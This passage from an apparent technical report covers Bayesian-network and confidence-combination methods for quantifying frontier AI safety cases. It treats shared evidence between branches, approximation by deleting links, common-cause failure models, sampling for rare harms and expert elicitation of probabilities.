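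A claim with many sub-claims is more of a problem. In the version with 20 hazards, the claim that the developers have dealt with all of them has 20 sub-claims and a rule, so its full table has about 2.1 million rows. But the table is an AND gate, so parent divorcing can replace it with a chain of small AND gates. The width of the whole tree then falls to 2, however many sub-claims each claim has. Even with a thousand claims, inference would only need products with eight entries each.

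Real arguments are rarely pure trees. Two claims may cite the same test results, or both may assume that the testers worked as hard to bring out dangerous behaviour as a real attacker would. They may also share context, such as the expectation that users will behave as they did in a trial. Each shared element creates a loop if it is uncertain.

A modeller can easily draw the loop in a way that has no effect. Suppose two claims cite the same evaluation report, and the modeller draws arrows from the report to both. The report's value is fixed, so it can't make the claims dependent. Doubt about the quality of the evaluation needs its own variable, with arrows to both claims. The fifth step of the conversion allows for this, but the product formula would count the shared doubt twice, so the analyst has to run inference on the network instead.

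Shared elements usually add little computation. Like any other common cause, each raises the width by at most one. Adding ten shared doubts to a tree of two-parent AND gates therefore gives a width of at most 12 and products of at most 8,192 entries.

### Two branches that rely on one evaluation

Suppose a developer claims that a model cannot help novices carry out known attacks (claim A) and cannot discover new kinds of attack by itself (claim B). Both claims rest on the same capability evaluation. Let V be the statement that the evaluation brought out everything the model can do, with probability 0.9. If V is true, A and B each hold with probability 0.95, independently. If V is false, the network assigns each claim probability 0, as in the conversion above.

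Each claim on its own has probability 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. The top claim needs both, so its probability is 0.9 × 0.95² = 0.812. If the analyst overlooks the shared evaluation and gives each branch its own copy of V, the result is 0.855² = 0.731.

The error is in the opposite direction when A and B are instead two lines of support for a single claim, either of which would be enough on its own.

| The top claim holds if | One shared evaluation | Separate copies |
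|---|---|---|
| Both branches hold | 0.812 | 0.731 |
| At least one branch holds | 0.898 | 0.979 |

In the second row, overlooking the shared evaluation reduces the doubt from about 10 per cent to about 2 per cent. Assuming independence understates belief in an argument that needs every branch and overstates it in one that relies on backups, which is the more dangerous mistake. A developer therefore can't call independence a cautious assumption without explaining how the branches combine.

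Modelling the dependence does not increase the width in this example. The largest groups are {V, A, B} and {A, B, T} with a shared evaluation, where T is the top claim, and only {A, B, T} with separate copies. Both graphs have width 2, and no product has more than eight entries. If three or more branches share the evaluation and a chain of AND gates joins them, the width is 3 instead of 2.

The two versions differ most after an incident. Suppose one shows that the model did help a novice, so A is false. In the shared network, the probability that the evaluation was sound falls from 0.9 to 0.31, and belief in B falls from 0.855 to 0.29. With separate copies, belief in B stays at 0.855, so the developer would still rely on the evaluation for B after its result for A had proved wrong.

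### Shared staff and equipment

Several branches can also depend on the same person or instrument. Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025) took up this problem in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument* after a released safety case turned out to rely on a piece of test equipment that had been out of calibration. This cast doubt on every test that had used the equipment, but the argument tree did not link those tests.

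Their example is an artificial but realistic safety case for a system that controls a train's power and brakes. It has 58 claims, 5 strategies and 42 items of evidence. The evidence is labelled with details such as who produced it, who approved it and when, and what equipment they used. A program searched for suspicious patterns and found that a fictional approver, Jane Green, had signed off a 29-page report less than three hours after receiving it. She had also approved almost all the other verification reports. When the program lowered confidence in everything she had approved, belief in the top claim fell by 67.68 per cent.

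Hobbs and colleagues' program changes the confidence in all the affected evidence at once and recalculates the tree, rather than adding the approver to the network as a variable. The tree combines sub-claims with noisy-OR gates and a similar noisy-AND. Each suspicion takes one quick pass, which gives the size of the loss if the suspicion is correct but not the probability that it is correct.

A full network would include the probability that Green's approvals deserve this lower confidence. If it were 5 per cent, and the original figure assumed that they did not, the average loss of belief would be 0.05 × 67.68, or about 3.4 per cent. If ten people or instruments might each be unreliable, cutset conditioning would give the exact average by solving the 105-node tree 1,024 times, which a laptop could do in seconds.

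### Networks that do not copy the argument

An analyst can also draw a network of what is known about the product, ignoring the layout of the written argument. An early example, *Formalising a Software Safety Case via Belief Networks* (Delic, Mazzanti and Strigini, 1995), came from SHIP, a European research project on the safety of hazardous industrial processes. The paper models a fictional company that makes software such as an emergency shutdown system. The company argues that its development process leaves few faults and that the finished software has passed 50,000 simulated demands without failing.

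A written safety case would probably put these two arguments in separate branches. In the SHIP network, both affect a single variable, the probability that the software fails when a plant needs it. This probability depends on how many faults remain after debugging and on each fault's chance of causing a failure on one demand. The test results depend on the probability of failure. Delic and colleagues took the starting probabilities from academic experiments with software.

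| Quantity | Before the test | After passing the test |
|---|---|---|
| Expected probability of failure per demand | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Chance of at least one failure in 500 demands, the system's lifetime | 6% | 0.04% |

The network also gave the software a 28 per cent chance of failing the test. Finding and fixing two faults beforehand changed the final expected failure probability by only about 5 per cent, because the company had expected to find about two. Delic and colleagues concluded that, in this case, enough testing was much stronger evidence than a good process.

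Some of the network's answers result from assumptions made for convenience. For instance, the model allowed at most 16 faults, so a company that found and fixed 16 would have to conclude that its software was perfect. The researchers accepted this because they would have stopped the exercise if debugging had turned up more than eight. They saw the network mainly as a way for experts to check whether their beliefs were consistent. Exact inference helps because any strange answer must then come from the model, not from approximation error.

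The SHIP network may also be wider than a converted argument with the same number of variables. The failure probability depends on the number of remaining faults and on every parameter that describes their sizes, so all these variables belong to one group, and many of them have more than two values. A modeller can't split the failure probability's table as easily as an AND gate's.

### Combining confidence without a network

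The simplest alternative to a network is to combine confidence figures using arithmetic. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) tried this on part of a safety case about cyber misuse. The claim was that a developer would need at most seven days to detect a new kind of attack and take its AI system offline. This claim had three sub-claims: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff update the safety case within five more days, and the system goes offline within another day.

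The calculation had seven inputs, with illustrative confidences between 0.6 and 0.9. Three measured how well the evidence supported the sub-claims, and the other four covered conditions such as whether the tests were realistic. Multiplying all seven gave an overall confidence of 0.17. The other method, the sum of doubts, subtracts the total doubt in the inputs from 1. The doubts came to 1.5, so it gave a confidence of zero. To reach 0.95 by either method, each input would need a confidence of about 0.993. Barrett and colleagues expected this to be very hard, especially for a complete safety case.

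Multiplication assumes that the inputs are independent. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that this is doubtful, because the same budget, team and research may affect monitoring, updating and shutdown. The sum of doubts gives a valid lower limit without any assumption about dependence, as Bloomfield and Rushby note, so Barrett and colleagues are mistaken in saying that it assumes independence too.

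The true confidence also cannot exceed that of the weakest input. The seven figures alone therefore allow any value from 0 to 0.6, depending on how the inputs are related. If every input has a confidence of 99.3 per cent, the range narrows to between 95.1 and 99.3 per cent. Dependence then has little effect on the confidence figure, although the remaining doubt could still vary by a factor of seven.

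Both methods came from earlier work by Bloomfield and Rushby on Assurance 2.0, their approach to writing and checking safety cases. In their 2025 report, they no longer recommend either for general use and instead choose a formula for each step of the argument based on how its sub-claims support the claim above. An assessor applies the formulas only after checking that the argument is logically sound and resolving any serious objections. The table shows their results for three sub-claims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8.

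| How the sub-claims are related | How to combine them | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Subtract the sum of the doubts from 1 | 0.55 |
| All needed, and independent | Multiply the confidences | 0.612 |
| Each builds on the one before | Multiply each confidence given the earlier sub-claims | 0.761 |
| Each covers a separate, equally important situation | Take the average | 0.85 |
| One covers everything the others do | Take the largest | 0.9 |
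| Each addresses the same concerns in an independent way | Subtract the product of the doubts from 1 | 0.997 |

The third row uses two extra estimates, 0.89 for the second sub-claim given the first and 0.95 for the third given the first two. In every case, the assessor then multiplies the result by the confidence that the step's conditions hold. Suppose testing gives 95 per cent confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and automated code analysis gives 90 per cent. If the two methods are independent, together they give 99.5 per cent. If the assessor is only 90 per cent confident that they are independent, the final figure is 89.5 per cent, which is lower than for testing alone.

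The same three confidences can give anything from 0.55 to 0.997, depending on the formula. Some of the formulas also calculate different things. Bloomfield and Rushby consider an argument with three separate cases that carry 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the risk and have confidences of 90, 95 and 80 per cent. The weighted average is 90.5 per cent, which is correct if exactly one of these cases will arise and the claim has to hold in that case. If safety requires all three sub-claims to be true, as in the example from Nešić and colleagues, and they are independent, the confidence is only 68.4 per cent.

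### Formulas and networks compared

The formulas can handle the shared evaluation if the assessor notices it. When the top claim needs both branches, the "builds on" formula uses the probability of B given A. If A holds, the evaluation must have been sound, so this probability is 0.95, and the formula gives 0.855 × 0.95 = 0.812, which matches the network's result. When either branch is enough on its own, taking the larger confidence gives 0.855, a safe lower limit on the exact answer of 0.898. The formula for independent support would give 0.979, which is far too high.

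In this example, the probability of B given A was easy to work out because the evaluation was directly below both claims. If the shared element were several levels down in two distant parts of the argument, finding that probability would require the same calculation that a Bayesian network performs. The formulas pass only one number up from each claim, and that number doesn't show where the doubt about the claim came from.

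Bloomfield and Rushby also reworked the seven-day example. They treat the three sub-claims as a sequence, each conditional on the earlier ones succeeding, and conclude that multiplying their confidences gives an exact answer of about 22 per cent, before allowing for the conditions on the step. As with the ransomware model, whether the answer is exact depends on how the experts understood the condition. They could judge a claim conditional on "within five days of detection" without considering whether fast detection is a sign of a well-funded team that would also update the safety case quickly. If they left this out, 22 per cent is probably too low.

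For steps with more complicated dependencies, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend adding a Bayesian network. In their example, software has passed its tests. An error in the specification can affect both the software and the procedure that decides whether a test result is correct, and both affect whether the software passes. This network has the same shape as the one for the shared evaluation, so its width is also 2.

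They argue that no program can derive such a network automatically, because the written argument does not record these dependencies. A network that merely copies the argument has the complexity of a Bayesian network without its main benefit. This objection also applies to the conversion by Nešić and colleagues, unless the safety case includes the shared doubts as claims.

Even a small network can be hard to check by hand. Bloomfield and Rushby report a 33 per cent chance that incorrect software passes its tests. This cannot follow from their printed table, which gives incorrect software a 5 per cent chance of passing if the checking procedure is correct and 30 per cent if it is not. Exact inference with the table's probabilities gives about 14 per cent. They stress that the numbers are invented, so the discrepancy doesn't affect their argument. But a reviewer of a real safety case would need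 the tables and the software to catch such an error, whereas a calculator is enough to check the formulas.

Experts must also estimate more probabilities for a network, though not always many more. With the AND tables that Nešić and colleagues use, a shared doubt needs only one probability, however many branches depend on it. More realistic tables also need the probability that each branch holds when the shared element fails. The two-branch example therefore needs two more estimates of how likely the model is to be harmless even though its evaluation missed something.

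## Comparisons of exact models with simplified and sampled ones

When a risk model is too wide to solve exactly, or needs more probabilities than experts can supply, an analyst can simplify it by dropping some dependencies, or keep the whole model and estimate its answers from random samples. Drawing more samples reduces sampling error, but it doesn't reduce the error from a dropped dependency. In a model of an attack, that error often makes the estimated probability of harm too low.

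### Five steps with and without the common cause

In the attack model with five steps, the exact probability of harm is 0.1 × 0.9⁵ + 0.9 × 0.1⁵ = 0.05906. If the analyst drops the common cause C and treats the steps as independent, the answer is 0.18⁵ = 0.00019, about 1/310 of the exact probability.

A less drastic simplification drops C but links the steps in a chain or some other tree. A step succeeds with probability 0.5 if the step it is linked to succeeds, so the tree gives 0.18 × 0.5⁴ = 0.01125. This is still about five times too low, because two successes are stronger evidence for C than one, and a tree lets each step depend on only one other. Adding more links between the steps gradually removes the error:

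| Model | Links | Probability of harm | Exact answer divided by this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent steps | 0 | 0.00019 | 310 |
| Best tree over the steps | 4 | 0.01125 | 5.2 |
| Best network of width 2 over the steps | 7 | 0.0496 | 1.19 |
| Best network of width 3 over the steps | 9 | 0.0585 | 1.01 |
| Every step linked to every other | 10 | 0.05906 | 1 |
| C linked to every step | 5 | 0.05906 | 1 |

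The star in the last row has width 1, excluding the harm itself, and needs 11 probabilities, while the fully linked model needs 31 to give the same answer. One well-chosen common cause can therefore be more useful than many links between pairs of steps.

The gap widens as the attack gets longer. With sixty steps, the exact probability of harm is about 0.0002, while the best tree over the steps gives about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹.

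### Chow–Liu trees

In 1968, C. K. Chow and C. N. Liu published an efficient method for finding the best tree. They measured the quality of a simplified model by its information loss:

loss = sum over all states x of P(x) × log(P(x) / P′(x))

where P is the exact probability of a state, P′ is its probability in the simplified model, and the logarithm is natural. The loss is zero only if the two models agree on every state. It is an average weighted by P, so states that almost never occur contribute little to it.

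Chow and Liu showed that the tree with the smallest loss is the one whose links have the largest total mutual information. The mutual information of two variables is the loss from treating them as independent. Their algorithm calculates it for every pair and adds links from strongest to weakest, skipping any link that would close a loop.

All ten pairs of attack steps have the same mutual information, about 0.063, so the 125 possible trees over the five steps are equally good, and each gives 0.01125. If the analyst includes C as a variable, its mutual information with each step is about 0.146, so the algorithm links C to every step and finds the exact model. But the algorithm can't add a common cause that the analyst has left out.

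### Deleting weak links

An analyst who already has a wide network can remove its weakest links instead of starting again with a tree. *Reduction of Computational Complexity in Bayesian Networks through Removal of Weak Dependences* (Kjærulff, 2013) describes a method for doing this, first presented in 1994. The method works on the junction tree, where a few large groups of variables usually take up most of the memory. Deleting a link between two variables splits the group that contains them into smaller ones. It may also make some fill-in edges unnecessary, which lets other groups split too.

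The information loss from a deletion is the mutual information of the two variables when the rest of their group is known. Losses from successive deletions add up, so the analyst can set a budget in advance. A standard inequality turns the total loss D into a limit on the error in any probability:

error ≤ √(D / 2)

Kjærulff stopped at a total loss of 0.001, which limits the error to about two percentage points. On four real networks from medicine and water treatment, the method reduced the size of the junction trees by 34 to 97 per cent. The largest tree, from a system for diagnosing nerve and muscle disorders, shrank from 183.5 million table entries to 7.3 million, which made exact calculation on the simplified network possible. The largest reductions came partly from fixing some variables at their normal values.

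A modeller can also delete an arrow before filling in the tables. Drury and colleagues note that removing one yes-or-no parent halves the child's table and that experts can usually judge which parents matter least, but they recommend deletion only if a parent has notably little influence. Expert judgment is often the only guide available. In a review that Drury and colleagues cite, 18 of 69 environmental risk models took their probabilities from experts alone.

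Merging values also shrinks tables. In *The diameter of a stochastic matrix*, Leonelli, Smith and Wright (2024) measure the resulting loss by comparing a table's diameter before and after the merger. The diameter is the largest difference between any two rows, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a network learned from a survey of Italian companies, merging two bands of company size left the diameter of the table for product innovation at 0.857. Merging regional with national markets cut the diameter of the table for public contracts from 0.344 to 0.111, which hid most of a real dependence.

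### A small average loss can hide a large error

Suppose harm occurs only if two safeguards both fail. Each fails with probability 1 in 1,000, and they fail together with probability 1 in 10,000. If the analyst deletes the link between them from the model, the estimated probability of harm becomes 1 in a million, which is 100 times too low.

The information loss from this deletion is about 0.00037, well within Kjærulff's budget. The inequality limits the error to about 0.014, and the actual error is 0.000099. The limit is too loose to be useful, because it is more than 100 times the probability of harm.

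An incident makes the error much larger. If the first safeguard has failed, the true probability that the second has failed too is 0.1, while the simplified model still gives 0.001. The error is now about ten percentage points, although the limit on the error before the incident was 1.4 points. Kjærulff warned that his inequality is only a rough guide once observations are included.

Choi, Chan and Darwiche (2012), in *On Bayesian Network Approximation by Edge Deletion*, take the observations into account from the start. When they delete an arrow, they average the child's table over the deleted parent's values, using the parent's probabilities given the observations. If those probabilities are unknown, they start with a guess and update it by repeatedly solving the simplified network.

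Whether an arrow can safely be deleted from a model depends on the question the model is used to answer. One example is the arrow from C to S5 in the five-step attack. If the analyst has seen the first four steps succeed, C holds with probability 0.9986, and the model without the arrow gives S5 a 0.899 chance of success, which is exactly right. With no observations, the same simplified model gives a probability of harm of 0.0118, which is five times too low.

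Choi and colleagues tested the method on six networks, with the variables at the ends of the arrows observed, and counted how often the most likely value of a variable changed. In one medical network, they reduced the largest table to 1.3 per cent of its original size, and the most likely value changed for about 2 per cent of variables. In a network about growing barley, they reduced the largest table to 3.5 per cent, and the most likely value changed for 17 to 20 per cent of variables. This test is reasonable for diagnosis, but it would miss the error in the two-safeguard example, because "no harm" is the most likely outcome whether harm has probability 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million.

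Setting very small probabilities to zero is even riskier for a model of rare harms. *Approximations in Bayesian Belief Universe for Knowledge Based Systems* (2013) tests this approach, which saves memory because the computer doesn't store the zeros. The errors were about a thousand times smaller than the worst-case limit, but they grew as the observations became less likely. If the method may discard a total probability of 0.001, a harm with probability 1 in 10,000 can disappear from the model.

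### Testing a deletion against the harm

The most direct way to test the effect of removing a link is to calculate the probability of harm with and without it and take the ratio. The analyst should repeat this for every observation and safeguard that the safety case considers. This test requires solving the original network, which may be feasible once, overnight, even if it is too slow for daily use. The method in *A Variational Approach for Approximating Bayesian Networks by Edge Deletion* (2012) also requires solving the original network, because it ranks links by the loss from deleting each one alone.

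Other measures don't require solving the original model, but they can understate the importance of links to rare harms. Leonelli and colleagues define the strength of an arrow as the largest change in the child's probabilities when only that parent changes. For the two safeguards, this is about 0.1, so the link is correctly rated as important. But an arrow that runs directly into the harm and raises its probability from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 has a strength of only about 0.0001, which looks negligible. Leonelli and colleagues chose a measure that gives little weight to rare events because errors in rare events seldom affect the decisions they had in mind, but a safety case may be entirely about a rare event.

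They also prove that errors shrink as they pass through tables with similar rows. In a small medical network, at most about 8 per cent of an error in the table for smoking reaches the chest X-ray result, so an input error of 0.05 would change the result by at most about 0.004. That change is small for an X-ray result but 40 times as large as a harm probability of 1 in 10,000.

The more recent *Trail-Weighted Influence Scores for Approximate Outcome Prediction in Bayesian Networks* (2026) scores each observation by multiplying the strengths of the arrows along each path from it to the outcome. It then leaves out observations with low scores, without changing the network. Tests on networks with loops, which are the ones where width makes exact inference difficult, are left to future work.

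For rare harms, a limit on the ratio of the true probability to the simplified one is more useful than a limit on their difference. The probability of a complete state is a product of one entry from each table. If a deletion changes one table, and no original entry is more than r times its replacement, the true probability of harm is at most r times the simplified one. For the two safeguards, the largest ratio is 0.1 / 0.001 = 100, which is exactly the size of the error. This check uses only the tables, so it works on a network of any width.

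*When do Numbers Really Matter?* (2011) gives a similar guarantee for changing a single number. The odds of any answer change by at most the same factor as that number's odds. Raising a probability from 0.02 to 0.036 multiplies its odds by about 1.8. In one of the paper's examples, that increase was enough to change an answer by 0.15. The same increase could raise a 1 in 10,000 probability of harm to at most about 1.8 in 10,000.

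The analyst can also delete a link cautiously, by using the parent value that makes the attack step most likely to succeed instead of averaging over the parent's values. In the five-step attack, deleting the arrow from C to S5 and always giving S5 a 0.9 chance of success yields a probability of harm of 0.0591, about 0.1 per cent too high. Doing the same for all five steps gives 0.9⁵ = 0.59, ten times too high. The result is an upper limit on the probability of harm as long as the success of a step never makes harm less likely. Cautious deletion works best when the analyst cuts few links and keeps the main common cause.

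### Learning a narrow network from data

With enough records, a program can search for the network that fits them best without exceeding a chosen width. Nie, Mauá and colleagues (2018), in *Advances in Learning Bayesian Networks of Bounded Treewidth*, note that Chow and Liu's algorithm solves this problem efficiently for width 1, but that the problem is NP-hard for any higher limit. Their exact method found the best networks of width 4 for six data sets with up to 17 variables within three hours. It found no network in that time for a data set with 100 variables, so larger problems need approximate searches.

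Scanagatta, Corani and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Bounded Treewidth Bayesian Networks with Thousands of Variables*, measured how much limiting a network's treewidth lowers its score. They ran four search methods for ten minutes each on 11 data sets, with a maximum width of 4, and compared the results with those of a program with no width limit. The score is the logarithm of the probability the network gives the data, minus a penalty for complexity, so higher scores (closer to zero) are better. The table shows six of the data sets. The last column divides the loss in score by the number of records that Nie and colleagues list for each data set.

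| Data set | Variables | Score without a limit | Best score at width 4 | Loss per record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nursery | 9 | −72,159 | −72,159 | 0 |
| adult | 15 | −200,142 | −200,363 | 0.007 |
| letter | 17 | −181,748 | −183,241 | 0.07 |
| mushroom | 22 | −53,104 | −55,785 | 0.33 |
| hill | 100 | −1,277 | −1,279 | 0.003 |
| community | 100 | −77,555 | −82,003 | 2.2 |

The width limit barely lowers the score on some data sets. On "community" the score falls by only 5.7 per cent, but the loss per record is about 2,000 times Kjærulff's budget of 0.001. Leaving aside the complexity penalty, the narrow network makes a typical record about nine times less likely. "Hill" has the same number of variables and loses almost nothing, so the number of variables does not predict how much a width limit lowers the score.

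Some of this loss comes from imperfect searching. Vaidyanathan and Szeider (2020), in *Turbocharging Treewidth-Bounded Bayesian Network Structure Learning*, took networks that other programs had found and repeatedly rebuilt parts of up to ten variables with an exact method. They tested widths of 2, 5 and 8 on data sets with up to 4,000 variables. Five minutes of rebuilding improved 73 per cent of the networks, and 15 minutes improved 82 per cent, so the original networks were often not the best possible at their width.

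The search methods of Scanagatta and colleagues also rule out some narrow networks. With a width limit of 2, they cannot recover a tree of width 2 in which each variable has two parents and every arrow leads towards a single final variable. A fault tree with two-input gates and no repeated events has this shape. In tests with 21 to 101 variables, the methods still scored higher than competing methods that could in theory have found the true network.

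A narrow network may even predict new data better than a wide one, because it is less likely to fit accidental patterns. Nie and colleagues cite earlier experiments that suggest this. But all these scores measure average fit to ordinary records. The "community" data set has 1,994 records, so a harm that occurs once in 10,000 cases would probably not appear in it. A network could therefore score well while giving that harm a badly wrong probability.

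### Common-cause factors

Reliability engineers have long faced this problem with backup equipment. Two pumps may fail together because of a flood, a design fault or a mistake by the same maintenance team, and engineers rarely have enough data to model each cause. The beta-factor model, which dates from the 1970s, replaces all of them with a single number. It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures come from a shared cause that disables every component in the group. If each of n components fails with probability p, then approximately

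P(all fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

Suppose three AI safeguards each fail with probability 1 in 100. If their failures are independent, the probability that all three fail is 1 in a million. If 10% of each safeguard's failures come from a shared cause that disables all three (β = 0.1), the probability is about 1 in 1,000. Adding a fourth safeguard of the same kind would hardly help, because the shared cause already accounts for nearly all the risk.

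The beta-factor model has the same star-shaped graph as the attack model, with a yes-or-no common cause at the centre, so it adds very little computation. It is also fairly accurate on the five-step attack. Any two steps both succeed with probability 0.09, which the model matches when β is 4/9. With that value, it gives a probability of 0.080 that all five steps succeed, about 35 per cent above the exact answer. A tree that matches the same pairs gives only a fifth of the exact answer. The beta-factor model errs on the side of caution here because its shared cause always affects every step, whereas even a highly capable AI system fails at some of them.

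More detailed versions use separate factors for failures that affect two, three or more components. Engineers estimate these factors from records of similar equipment. AI developers have no comparable records of safeguards failing together, so they would have to rely on judgment or on tests that attack several safeguards at once.

### Limits that assume nothing about dependence

If the analyst knows the probability of each event but nothing about how they are related, the joint probability still has limits. All the events cannot happen more often than the least likely one, so

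max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all happen) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

The probability that all five steps of the attack succeed is between 0 and 0.18. The exact answer, 0.059, is about a third of the upper limit, while the answer that assumes independence is close to the bottom of the range. For three safeguards that each fail with probability 1 in 100, the probability that all three fail could be as high as 1 in 100. A developer who claims a risk of 1 in a million therefore needs strong evidence about the dependence between the safeguards and about each one separately.

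An exact calculation for a small group of steps tightens the upper limit on the attack's probability of success, because the attack cannot succeed more often than all the steps in that group succeed together. The limit is 0.09 with two steps and 0.0738 with three, and the second figure is only 25 per cent above the exact answer. For a wide model, a team could use the largest group of steps whose exact calculation fits in memory.

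A similar limit applies when harm can occur in several ways. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, however the events depend on each other. An analyst can apply this to the minimal cut sets of a fault tree. In the earlier aircraft example, the plane crashes if the fuel runs out (probability 0.3) or both rotors fail (probability at most 0.4), so the probability of a crash is at most 0.7. The exact figure was 0.412. The limit is useless if the sum exceeds 1.

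### How many samples a rare harm needs

Plain sampling draws a value for each variable in turn, parents first, and counts how often harm occurs. One sample takes time proportional to the number of variables, regardless of the network's width. Plain sampling is often sufficient for a harm that is not rare. About 18,000 samples estimate any probability to within one percentage point with 95 per cent confidence, even in a network with a width of 1,000.

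Rare harms need many more samples. With N samples and a harm of probability p, the relative standard error of the estimate is

√((1 − p) / (N × p))

Estimating the probability of a 1 in 10,000 harm with a relative standard error of 10 per cent takes about a million samples, which will contain about 100 cases of harm, give or take 10. For a network of 1,000 variables, this takes about a billion simple steps, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds or minutes. A harm with a probability of 1 in a billion would need 100,000 times as many samples for the same precision.

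Showing that a harm is rare takes fewer samples than measuring its probability. If about 30,000 plain samples include no case of harm, the analyst can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the model's probability of harm is below 1 in 10,000.

Discarding samples that do not match the observations multiplies the number of draws needed. If an incident report has probability 1 in 1,000, only one sample in 1,000 matches it, so a million useful samples would take a billion draws. The usual alternative fixes the observed variables and weights each sample by the probability of the observations in that sample. This wastes less computation, but if the observations are unlikely in nearly every sample, a few samples get almost all the weight and the estimate remains poor.

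### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws samples from an altered model in which harm is more common. The analyst corrects for this by weighting each sample by its probability in the real model divided by its probability in the altered one. The estimated probability of harm is the sum of the weights of the samples in which harm occurs, divided by the total number of samples.

The sixty-step attack is a good example. Its probability of harm is about 0.00018, so plain sampling needs about 560,000 samples for a 10 per cent error. Suppose the altered model assumes that C holds and raises each step's chance of success from 0.9 to 0.99. Harm then occurs in 55 per cent of samples, and each of those samples has the same weight:

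0.1 × (0.9 / 0.99)⁶⁰ = 0.00033

Multiplying this by 0.55 gives 0.00018 again, and about 83 samples are enough for the same accuracy. Leaving out the case where C does not hold lowers the answer by less than 10⁻⁶⁰.

The altered model may rarely or never sample a route to harm that the analyst has not thought of. Suppose a second kind of attack has a probability of 0.001, but the altered model produces it only once in 100,000 samples. A run of 1,000 samples will almost certainly miss it and give an estimated risk of 0.00018, although the true risk is nearly seven times as high. The standard error will still be small, because it depends only on the samples drawn. An analyst can reduce this danger by drawing some samples from the original model and by using several altered models, each aimed at a different route.

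### Why no approximation method always works

Sampling avoids the dependence on width only for some questions. Nie and colleagues cite proofs by Paul Dagum and Michael Luby (1993) and Dan Roth (1996) that even approximate inference is NP-hard in general.

Guaranteeing a small relative error is hard for the same reason as exact inference. An analyst can turn a logic formula into a network in which a particular event has a positive probability exactly when the formula has a solution. An answer guaranteed to be within 10 per cent of the true probability, or even within a factor of a million, must be zero when the true probability is zero and positive otherwise, so the analyst could use it to tell whether the formula has a solution. The positive probability can be as small as 2⁻ⁿ for n variables, so plain sampling would almost never produce the event.

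With observations, guaranteeing even a rough absolute accuracy is hard. A method that always gave conditional probabilities to within 0.49 could find a solution to any satisfiable Boolean formula. Given a network that encodes the formula, the method would estimate the probability that the first variable is true, conditional on the formula being true. The estimate must be at least 0.51 if the variable is true in every solution, since the correct answer is then 1, and at most 0.49 if it is false in every solution. If some solutions have it true and others false, either value can be chosen. Choosing the more likely value therefore always leaves at least one solution, and repeating this for each variable, with earlier choices fixed, finds one.

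These proofs do not depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Like the results on exact inference, they concern the worst case. A particular risk model may be easy to sample, especially if its harms are not extremely rare and its observations are reasonably likely. But a developer cannot assume that approximation makes every wide model tractable.

### Which errors a safety argument can accept

Suppose a safety case claims that the probability of harm is below 1 per cent, and the five-step attack model is correct. The true probability is 5.9 per cent, so the claim is false. A model with independent steps gives 0.019 per cent, so the claim would pass easily. The best tree gives 1.1 per cent, so the claim would narrowly fail. The beta-factor model gives 8 per cent and the dependence-free limit is 18 per cent, so the claim would correctly fail under either.

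An error that overstates the harm is acceptable in this kind of argument, although it may lead a developer to hold back a safe system or spend money on the wrong safeguard. Random sampling error is also acceptable if the developer compares the upper confidence limit, not the central estimate, with the threshold. In the ransomware model of Murray and colleagues, a sampling error of 10 per cent would be tiny compared with the experts' uncertainty.

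The developer needs an upper bound on any error that could make the harm look less likely. This includes errors from deleting a link between safeguards that back each other up, between the steps of an attack, or between a common cause and the events it influences. Average measures such as information loss can help the analyst choose which links to delete, but they do not usefully bound the error for rare harms. The developer can get a bound from a cautious deletion, the ratio test on the tables, an exact calculation for part of the model, or the dependence-free formula.

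A developer cannot establish how much a safeguard helps from upper limits alone. The filter from the three-step example halves the first step's chance of success when C holds. In the five-step attack, it lowers the exact probability of harm by 0.030, from 0.059 to 0.030 after rounding. The dependence-free upper limit falls by 0.045, from 0.18 to 0.135, which overstates the benefit by half. To prove a benefit, the developer would need a lower limit on the risk without the filter that is above the upper limit with it. The dependence-free lower limit is zero, so the developer cannot use it to prove that the filter reduces the risk at all.

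## Expert reviews of whether computation is the bottleneck

People who build and review risk models mostly find it harder to supply the probabilities that go into a model than to compute the probability of harm from them. A nuclear case study from 1998, a NASA review from 2016 and a 2026 paper on an AI risk workshop all support that view, but they provide little evidence about models much larger than those built so far.

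### The case for few parameters

The workshop brought together 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, probabilistic risk modelling and AI governance. Jackson and colleagues published the findings in 2026, combined with their own later analysis. Several of them helped to create the SaferAI cyberattack models or the phishing network, the two approaches that their paper compares. The paper does not report how many participants held each view.

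Workshop participants reached no consensus on whether fault trees, event trees, Bayesian networks or some other structure suits a given AI risk. Jackson and colleagues advise teams to choose carefully, because the structure is hard to change later and results from differently structured models are hard to compare.

Possible correlations between parameters are a stronger reason to keep the number of parameters small. A model with k parameters has k(k − 1)/2 pairs that might be correlated, so five parameters have 10 pairs and ten have 45. Most current models assume that the parameters are independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it evade detection. But modelling these correlations can require new parameters, and uncertainty about those may defeat the purpose of adding them.

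Counting pairs can overestimate the work involved. In a ten-step version of the attack model, the common cause C accounts for all 45 pairwise correlations with only 21 probabilities.

A link can be worth including in a model even if it widens the range of answers. Suppose three safeguards each fail with probability 1 in 100, and experts can say only that a shared cause accounts for between 1 and 20 per cent of each one's failures. The probability that all three fail is then between about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 500. Assuming independence gives a single figure of 1 in a million, which is at least 100 times too low if the experts are right.

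Participants broadly agreed that the field will need several models. A model that works for deciding whether a system has crossed a risk threshold may not work for comparing safeguards. Analysts can also check models with different assumptions against one another, and two models that give different estimates of total damage may still rank the safeguards in the same order. Agreement between models is much weaker evidence if they all assume independence. Jackson and colleagues suggest averaging models as weather forecasters do, with more weight on those that predict well, but there is almost no outcome data on catastrophic AI risks from which to calculate the weights.

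Jackson and colleagues mention the cost of inference only briefly, and none of their research priorities concerns faster algorithms. They give much more space to who should supply the numbers. Few people know both the risk domain and AI well. Skilled general forecasters may lack the technical knowledge, and language models simulating experts may share the biases of the systems under assessment. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also finds that researchers have not properly explored how to use expert elicitation for the most advanced AI, or what its limits are.

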